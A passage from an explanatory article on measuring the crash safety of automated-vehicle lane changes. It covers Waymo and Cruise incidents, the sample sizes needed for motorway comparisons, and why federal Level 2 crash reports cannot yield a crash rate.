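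Planners make that small sideways movement partly to test whether the other driver will yield, and here the other driver appears to have taken it for a cut-in. The event is also excluded from Waymo's comparison with human drivers, because police records count only vehicles that make contact and Waymo leaves out its own no-contact crashes to match. The comparison is fair to both sides, but neither count includes a car whose lane change makes another driver swerve and crash, unless something hits the first car. The lane change on Interstate 24 that forced hard braking would not appear in any crash record either.

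In February 2016, a test car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, pulled to the right of a wide lane in Mountain View, California, and stopped because sandbags blocked its way. According to Google's report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, the car then moved back towards the middle of the lane as a bus came up from behind. The move relied on the bus yielding, and the test driver, who saw the bus, also expected it to slow down. It did not, and the car touched its side at under 2 mph. Nobody was hurt.

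Cruise cars sideswiped each other in two incidents in April and May 2023. Teoh and colleagues mention these only as minor and as complicating the crash count, and do not say whether any of the cars was changing lanes.

### Motorways and lorries

Waymo's published comparison does not cover motorways, where it has driven only limited miles. City figures are no substitute, because human drivers have 1.7 to 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on city streets as on motorways, according to Scanlon and colleagues. A company that compared its motorway driving with an all-roads average would look much safer than it was.

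Motorways also need more miles before a difference shows up. Scanlon and colleagues ask for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, which gives:

miles needed = (1.96 × √h + 0.84 × √a)² ÷ (h − a)²

In this formula, h is the human crash rate and a the automated one, both per million miles, and the result is in millions of miles. Human drivers on Phoenix motorways have 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. If a quarter of these were lateral, h would be 0.175. A fleet with 75 percent fewer lateral injury crashes would then need about 58 million motorway miles to demonstrate the reduction, and one with 25 percent fewer would need about 660 million. Waymo reached 271 million miles on city streets only in 2026.

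There are very few crash records for automated lorries. Wiacek's data contain 37 crashes of heavy automated vehicles in four years, without a breakdown by type.

### Why Level 2 lane changes have no crash rate

Level 2 cars make most of the automated lane changes on motorways, and their safety record is the hardest to interpret. Federal crash reports cover them too. *Driving with Influence* analysed 657 crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems and 715 of vehicles with higher automation, and found that the vehicles' movements before the crash and the type of collision were among the clearest differences between the two groups. Researchers can therefore count the Level 2 cars that crashed while changing lanes, but they lack a count of the lane changes that went well.

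Crash reports don't include the number of lane changes made, so they can't be used on their own to calculate a crash rate. If a carmaker reports 50 lane-change crashes in a year, the rate is one per million if its cars made 50 million assisted lane changes, but one per 100,000 if they made 5 million. The reports do have a "Mileage" field, but *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) lists it as the mileage of the vehicle that crashed, so it doesn't show how far the fleet travelled. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also warns against treating the crash counts as estimates of risk.

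A fair comparison needs the miles driven with the system switched on, by type of road, rather than total mileage, because drivers mostly use these systems on motorways, where people crash less anyway. The reports also include any crash in which the system was on at some point in the previous 30 seconds. At 100 km/h a car travels more than 800 m in that time, long enough for the driver to switch the system off and make a bad lane change by hand. Carmakers whose vehicles automatically send back data also learn of more crashes than those that rely on customer complaints, so a company that monitors its vehicles more carefully can appear to have a worse safety record.

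Investigators can act without a crash rate because they only need to show that a design is defective. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.9 million Teslas with the company's Level 2 system, after 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes or fires. The alleged violations included running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic, which Regulation 171 would forbid.

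In April 2026, IIHS told NHTSA that the agency's reporting order is the only national crash-reporting requirement for automated vehicles. Teoh and colleagues want companies with Level 4 fleets to report their miles by month, place and type of supervision. The same rule for Level 2 systems would make it possible to calculate their crash rate per mile. A rate per lane change would also require a count of automated lane changes, which manufacturers are well placed to supply because their software carries out the manoeuvre.
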